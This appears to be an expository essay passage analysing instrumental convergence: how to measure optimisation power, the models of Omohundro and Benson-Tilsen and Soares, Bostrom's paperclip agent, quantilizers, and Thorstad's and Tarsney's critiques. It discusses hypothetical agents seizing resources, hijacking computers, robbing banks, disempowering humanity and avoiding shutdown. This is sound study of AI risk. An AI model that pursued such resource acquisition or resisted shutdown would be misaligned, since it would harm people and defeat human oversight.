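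Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This can leave many pairs unranked. If one agent uses ten hours and £100 and another uses five hours and £200 to get the same result, we need a rate of exchange between time and money to rank them. Market prices provide one, but Yudkowsky objected that they depend on how well the market values things, so we can't use them to measure the market's own intelligence. Using an agent's own spending to set the rate has a similar problem, because the agent may value two units of computing speed as much as one of memory only because it uses speed badly.

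Bits also don't measure how hard a problem is for a good method. A reader of the same post compared two requirements for a file of ten million bits. The first is that no two neighbouring bits are the same, which leaves two solutions and scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is that the file plays as a pleasant song, which has far more solutions and so scores less. Yet a short program solves the first, while most people would find the second much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first would be harder for someone who could only try files at random and learn whether each one worked. It seems easy because we see the pattern at once.

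### Shortfall from the best possible result

Someone with a single objective has no reason to maximise bits per unit of resource. She should use more of the resource whenever that improves the result, even if it lowers the ratio. We can judge how well she uses what she has by comparing her result with the best one possible with the same amount of the resource.

The two projects yield 2√x and √y, and the best total from a budget of b is √(5b). Suppose the default chance of a total yield of v or more is 2^(−v), so each unit of yield is worth one bit. One agent splits a budget of 100 optimally, into 80 and 20, while another splits a budget of 5 equally.

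| | Agent with 100 units | Agent with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Yield, and optimisation power in bits | 22.36 | 4.74 |
| Bits per unit of budget | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Best possible yield | 22.36 | 5.00 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.26 |

The agent with 5 units gets over four times as many bits per unit of budget, even though it is the only one that makes a mistake. The agent with 100 units could get 1 bit per unit by spending only 5 units well, but it would lose more than three quarters of its yield.

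For survival, we have to compare chances instead of outcomes, since even a good policy may end in death. In the earlier example, a person divides her money between preventing heart disease and preventing infection. She has a 76% chance of survival if she spends nothing, so she scores 0.40 bits if she lives, however well she spent her money. Her shortfall from the best achievable chance does depend on how well she spent it. With £1,000, an equal split gives her an 85.2% chance, 2.8 percentage points below the best split. With £3,000, spending everything on her heart gives her 94.1%, 1.5 points below the best.

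We can also express a result as a share of the possible improvement over a default, which here is spending nothing. With these choices, she achieves 77% of the possible improvement when she has £1,000 and 92% when she has £3,000. These shares depend on the default, but not on the unit or zero of utility. Wealth alone no longer counts as skill, because a larger budget also raises the best possible result.

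However, calculating a shortfall requires knowing the best feasible result, which may be harder than judging whether the actual result was unusual. If thinking uses up the budget, the comparison should be with the best program the agent's machine could run, as in bounded optimality.

A small shortfall also doesn't imply a large effect on the world. If the agent with 100 units put all of them into the second project, it would get only 10 of a possible 22.36, but that is still twice what the agent with 5 units could get with no shortfall.

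## Agents with one goal and the demand for resources

Having more resources can make up for using them poorly, so any agent with a goal seems to have a reason to acquire more, as well as to use what it has well. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that artificial agents would try to acquire more resources, even if this harmed other people, unless their designers prevented it.

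### From using resources to acquiring them

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considers how to divide a fixed amount of memory between two programs to minimise their total running time. By the rule of equal marginal returns, the best division gives both programs the same marginal speedup. He applies this rule to everything a system can divide among its parts, such as storage, learning time and the accuracy of its calculations, and calls it the resource balance principle. He thinks it also applies to animals, for example to the relative sizes of the heart and lungs.

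In the talk *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) then moves from dividing resources to acquiring them. He claims that for almost any goal, an agent can do better with more money, energy or power. He calls the resulting tendency to acquire these resources a drive, but adds that a careful choice of utility function can counteract it. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

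The resource balance principle does not imply a drive to acquire resources. It requires the marginal returns to be equal, but they may all be zero, or too small to justify getting more. An agent has a reason to acquire another unit only if the gain from having it (the shadow price of the agent's budget) exceeds the loss from acquiring it, with both measured by the agent's objective. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists efficiency and resource acquisition as separate drives, and an agent can have the first without the second.

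Suppose two programs take 100/x and 400/y seconds when they have x and y units of memory. With 30 units, the best division is 10 and 20, for a total of 30 seconds, and one more unit would save about a second. If each extra unit takes a quarter of a second to free up, the system should double its memory to 60 units. Freeing the extra 30 units takes 7.5 seconds and cuts the running time to 15 seconds. If each extra unit takes 2 seconds to free up, the system should keep the 30 units it has. In both cases, the marginal speedup from extra memory is the same for the two programs.

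The demand for resources also depends on the horizon. If the system will run both programs a thousand times, 2 seconds per unit is small relative to the benefit, so it should expand to about 670 units. An agent that could run out of resources has another reason to hold more than it currently needs.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the missing premise for agents with very advanced technology. He argues that such an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose and could acquire them with little effort. A single self-copying spacecraft might eventually colonise much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for it or build stronger defences around it. An agent that discounts the future might still keep expanding, because it gives less weight now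 to the resources needed to launch a later spacecraft as well as to those the spacecraft will collect.

Bostrom also says the premise may fail for agents that can't easily acquire resources or put them to use, since they may often find that acquisition isn't worth the effort. It may also fail for agents with equally powerful rivals, who may already have taken everything within reach.

### The regional allocation model

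*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The world consists of n regions, each of which is in one of a finite number of states. At every step, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Each action changes the state of its region and determines which resources the agent gets back. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

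Only the final states count, and their utilities add up:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the utility the agent assigns to it. The agent chooses a plan with the highest total. Four definitions describe when it will take resources from a region:

- The agent is indifferent to a region if all the region's states have the same utility.
- A null action brings in no resources beyond those the agent put into the region.
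- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action brings in new ones.
- A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources which that plan doesn't need elsewhere.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to region i and has a plan with only null actions there. The first lemma is that if a compatible cheap lunch exists in region i, the agent can add it to the plan without losing any utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by showing that, at each step of the plan, the agent has at least as many resources as it would without the cheap lunch, so it can still take the same actions in the other regions. Those regions end in the same states, and the agent doesn't care how region i ends.

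The lemma shows only that the agent may take resources from region i, while the main theorem states when it must. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a compatible cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan that yields more than u in the other regions. Then every optimal plan includes a non-null action in region i.

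In the proof, let k be the fixed utility of region i. Any plan with only null actions in region i yields at most u + k, because it has no extra resources to use elsewhere. The cheap lunch and the plan it supplies with resources together yield more than u + k, so no plan with only null actions in region i is optimal.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible, though some regions count for more than others. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit.

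Suppose region g has four 0s, and each 1 there is worth one unit of utility. Region h has four 1s, and the agent is indifferent to it. Without touching h, the agent can burn two bits in g and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits in h instead, it can turn every bit in g into a 1, for a utility of 4. Because using h yields more utility, the theorem applies, and the agent strips h of its resources.

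A further theorem covers agents that care about region i. The result still holds if the region's best and worst states differ in utility by at most d and the extra resources would yield more than u + d elsewhere. Suppose each 1 in h is worth w to the agent, so that d is 4w. The theorem guarantees that the agent will take resources from h if 4 is more than 2 + 4w, or equivalently if w is below 0.5. If w is 0.6, the agent would leave h alone, because that gives it 2.4 from h and 2 from g.

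The theorem's conditions include the premise Omohundro's argument needed. A cheap lunch returns everything it uses, so the agent loses nothing by acquiring resources, and the requirement to beat u means the extra resources are worth something. The agent also acts in every region at once, so working in h never delays its work in g. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious.

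Their definition of a cheap lunch is also narrower than the idea behind it. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. But the definition requires every action to return what it used, so a panel qualifies only if it returns that energy within a single step. The proof would also work for slower returns, as long as the agent could carry out the whole plan.

We can now suppose that the agent starts with no energy and must use some to reach h. If the journey takes one unit of energy, the agent burns one bit in g to make it and can turn the remaining three into 1s, which is better than staying at home. If the journey takes two units, the agent ends with two 1s, the same as if it had stayed. If it takes three, the agent ends with only one 1 and should stay at home, even though h holds more energy than the journey uses.

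Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a machine with no preferences about people would leave them alone if taking their resources used up more than it gained. They think this is implausible on Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and living matter holds about another 10⁸ joules per square metre. They add that finding more energy in space would not be a reason to leave the Earth's energy untouched. They think a powerful agent would trade with people only as long as trade brought it more than force.

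These figures show the potential gain. The potential loss depends on how easily people could resist, which the model doesn't determine. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* described the paper as proving that agents with many different goals will seek resources. A reader of the post made the related point that a toy model can show this happening within the model, but that further work is needed to find out whether the result survives changes to the model and applies to the real world. The reader expected the result to do both.

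### A goal with a fixed target

An agent may keep using resources even after it has achieved its goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it maximises expected utility, it can use more resources to check its work repeatedly. Each check is worth much less than the last, but the agent will continue unless something else has higher expected utility. Bostrom assumes that there is no relevant downside for the agent.

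Suppose each unit of resource halves the chance of failure, which is 100% with no resources. With r units, the chance of success is 1 − 2^(−r), and it rises at a rate of 0.693 × 2^(−r) per unit. This rate never reaches zero, so if resources are free, the agent always has a reason to acquire more.

Now suppose each unit costs 0.001, on a scale where success is worth 1. The net value is

1 − 2^(−r) − 0.001r

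This is highest where 0.693 × 2^(−r) = 0.001, which gives r = 9.4. The agent stops there, with a 0.14% chance of failure. If it can acquire only whole units, it stops at nine, because the tenth would reduce the chance of failure by slightly less than 0.001.

Even a very low cost per unit can keep demand modest. If each unit costs a millionth, the agent stops at 19.4 units. But the stopping point depends on how quickly checking removes doubt. If the chance of failure is 1/(1 + r) instead, the agent stops at 30.6 units when each costs 0.001, and at 999 when each costs a millionth. By contrast, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may have no stopping point. If every unit makes another paperclip, and a paperclip is always worth more to the agent than a unit costs, it should keep acquiring units as long as it can.

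An agent that cares only about making 32 paperclips has no reason to save energy or money for its own sake. Its designer could add a penalty for using them, but it would then be weighing success against something else, and its objective would no longer be binary. Alternatively, acquiring resources could endanger the paperclips themselves, perhaps because the owners of the resources would fight back. If each unit has a 0.1% chance of ruining the whole project, the chance of success is

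(1 − 2^(−r)) × 0.999^r

This also peaks at about 9.4 units, even though the agent values only success. Bostrom's agent therefore keeps expanding only if acquiring resources is safe as well as free.

### Designs that limit the demand

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the behaviour in their model. Designers could give the agent a utility function that creates the right incentives in the regions where people live, or they could avoid building powerful agents that maximise utility. Researchers have proposed several designs that take the second approach.

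A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches a threshold, instead of looking for the best plan. If the threshold is a 99% chance of making the 32 paperclips, about 6.6 units of resources are enough when each unit halves the chance of failure. But a plan that uses a million units also reaches the threshold, and the agent may choose that plan simply because it considers it first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that one reliable way to satisfice is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit.

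Jessica Taylor's quantilizer chooses at random among the better actions. Its designer specifies a fraction q and a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and draws one of these in proportion to its original probability.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. The plan with the highest chance of success hijacks other people's computers to run extra checks. A maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q at 10% picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it hijacks the computers 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so it can multiply the expected harm by at most 1/q. Among all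 policies that respect this limit on each action's probability, a quantilizer maximises expected utility.

How well the constraint protects against harm depends on the base distribution. If half of the plans a person might think of are harmful, the quantilizer could choose a harmful one every time. Lowering q improves the expected results but weakens the protection, and with q at 0.1% the quantilizer would always hijack the computers. The risk also accumulates over repeated choices. Over 100 independent choices like this one, a quantilizer with q at 10% has a 63% chance of hijacking computers at least once, compared with about 10% for someone who draws from the base distribution.

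In other designs, the user specifies a range for the expected result instead of asking for the highest possible one, and the agent looks for any policy whose expected result falls within that range. Telling the agent to make success as likely as possible would lead to endless checking again, so the user also asks for a chance of success below 100%. If each unit of resources halves the chance of failure, an agent that must succeed with a probability between 94% and 96% needs between 4.1 and 4.6 units. More checking would raise the probability above 96%.

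An agent of this kind doesn't maximise the result or the chance of success, and its choices may not fit any utility function over outcomes. For example, if its expected output must be between 30 and 34 paperclips, a policy that makes none and a policy that makes 64 are both unacceptable, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them is acceptable because the average is 32. Expected utility can't produce this ranking, because it never ranks a mixture above both of the options it mixes.

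An agent that aims for a range may still choose a destructive policy, because many policies can reach the range. It could seize a thousand units, make success almost certain, and then throw the paperclips away 5% of the time. To prevent this, its designers need another rule for choosing among the policies that reach the range. If that rule is to pick the policy that uses the fewest resources, the agent is optimising again, now for low resource use.

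### Thorstad's challenges to the theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about artificial agents often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

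An agent with a single objective has no other values to restrain it. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank if it expected this to lead to more wins, given the chance of getting caught. The bank example therefore supports Thorstad's case only if advanced agents will have several aims, or a single aim that takes other people into account.

Thorstad raises five general challenges to theorems about power-seeking. The first, which he calls premise shifting, is that many theorems establish something other than the claim about catastrophe, such as that agents tend to keep their options open. The second, the wise fool problem, is that in the models, agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent and respond to reasons against doing so.

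His third challenge, designer neutrality, is that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show what might happen if they used no judgement, but not what is likely to happen when they do. The fourth, threat durability, is that a simple technical change might remove the danger in the model. The fifth, amorality, is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

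Bostrom's paper partly answers the second and fifth challenges. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, because skill at prediction and planning doesn't by itself bring concern for others. An agent might therefore understand why people object to its plans and remain unmoved. This answers the claim that very capable agents must be moral, but not Thorstad's complaint that defenders of the theorems haven't shown that such agents are likely to be amoral.

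All five challenges apply to the regional model. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent that doesn't care about people would take their resources, and compares this with his own treatment of coffee beans. The result for agents that do care shows that they may move resources between regions, as most decision-makers sometimes should. It doesn't show that they would take enough to disempower humanity. Philosophers have long debated similar trade-offs between people, nations and generations, and he thinks the model adds little to what they already knew.

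He also objects that the designers choose how much each region counts. They could give a high weight to the region where people live, and the agent would prefer to move resources into it. In the Bit Universe, this does stop the agent from stripping h if each 1 in h is worth more than half as much as a 1 in g.

But a high weight doesn't protect the way people want to live. Suppose the people in h want its bits to stay as 1, 0, 1, 0. If the agent values each 1 in h twice as much as a 1 in g, it will burn two bits in g and use the energy to turn both 0s in h into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point when they argue that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match the agent's. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't support this claim. He is right about the theorems, so whether the claim holds depends on how well designers can specify what people want.

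Some of Thorstad's other remedies would do little to restrain an agent with a fixed target. He suggests bounded utility, but the agent that makes 32 paperclips already has that, and it keeps acquiring resources if they are free and safe. He also suggests risk aversion, which under Buchak's theory makes no difference when the objective is binary. His proposal that the agent multiply an action's utility by the probability that people would judge the action not to be catastrophic is more promising. A destructive plan with a 99.9% chance of success but only a 10% chance of passing that judgement scores about 0.10, while a modest plan with a 99% chance of success that is almost certain to pass scores about 0.99. This depends on the agent predicting people's judgements accurately, and Thorstad acknowledges that there is much more to say about it.

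Thorstad makes similar objections to a later theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem implies that, under most ways of reassigning rewards among the states an agent could reach, the agent does better by keeping its options open than by shutting down. Suppose an agent can remain for ever in any one of five states, one of which is shutdown. If we shuffle five different rewards among the states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a fifth of the arrangements.

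Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With sixteen such states and four others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 80% of the time. If most agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

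### What follows without knowing the goal

Thorstad also draws on results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow about which instrumental aims follow from few assumptions about an agent's designers. Thorstad reports that only three do, and that acquiring resources is not one of them. The three are tendencies for agents to preserve their options, preserve their current goals and leave less of the future to chance.

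The first of these aims might support a demand for resources, since more resources often bring more options. But Gallow argues that taking power from people might remove options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes a bias towards preserving options from a bias towards maximising the chance that they remain. An agent with the first bias might avoid closing off an option but use no resources to protect it.

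These results concern agents whose goals we don't know, so they don't show that an agent with a particular goal, such as winning chess games, has little use for resources. For that agent, we can ask directly how much another unit of a resource would improve its play and what acquiring it would require.

Philosophers still disagree about how much we can predict without such knowledge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, extends his criticism to the informal arguments and concludes that neither they nor the theorems support a claim strong enough to imply an existential threat. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Using an abstract model from decision theory, he finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction,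 because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

A steelworks is probably more useful than a data centre to an agent that wants to make paperclips, and a data centre is probably more useful to one that wants to calculate digits of pi. An option that gives the agent both is at least as useful for either goal as an option that gives it only one, provided the agent gives up nothing else to have both. For the same reason, the regional model's comparison between having a cheap lunch and not having one doesn't depend on what the agent wants elsewhere, since the cheap lunch only adds to the agent's resources.

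Tarsney concludes that the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled almost everything would have almost anything another option could offer, so its particular goal would matter less. The risk of attempting a takeover would still matter. An agent that already has a 99.9% chance of making its 32 paperclips should not attempt a takeover that has a 1% chance of ending the project.
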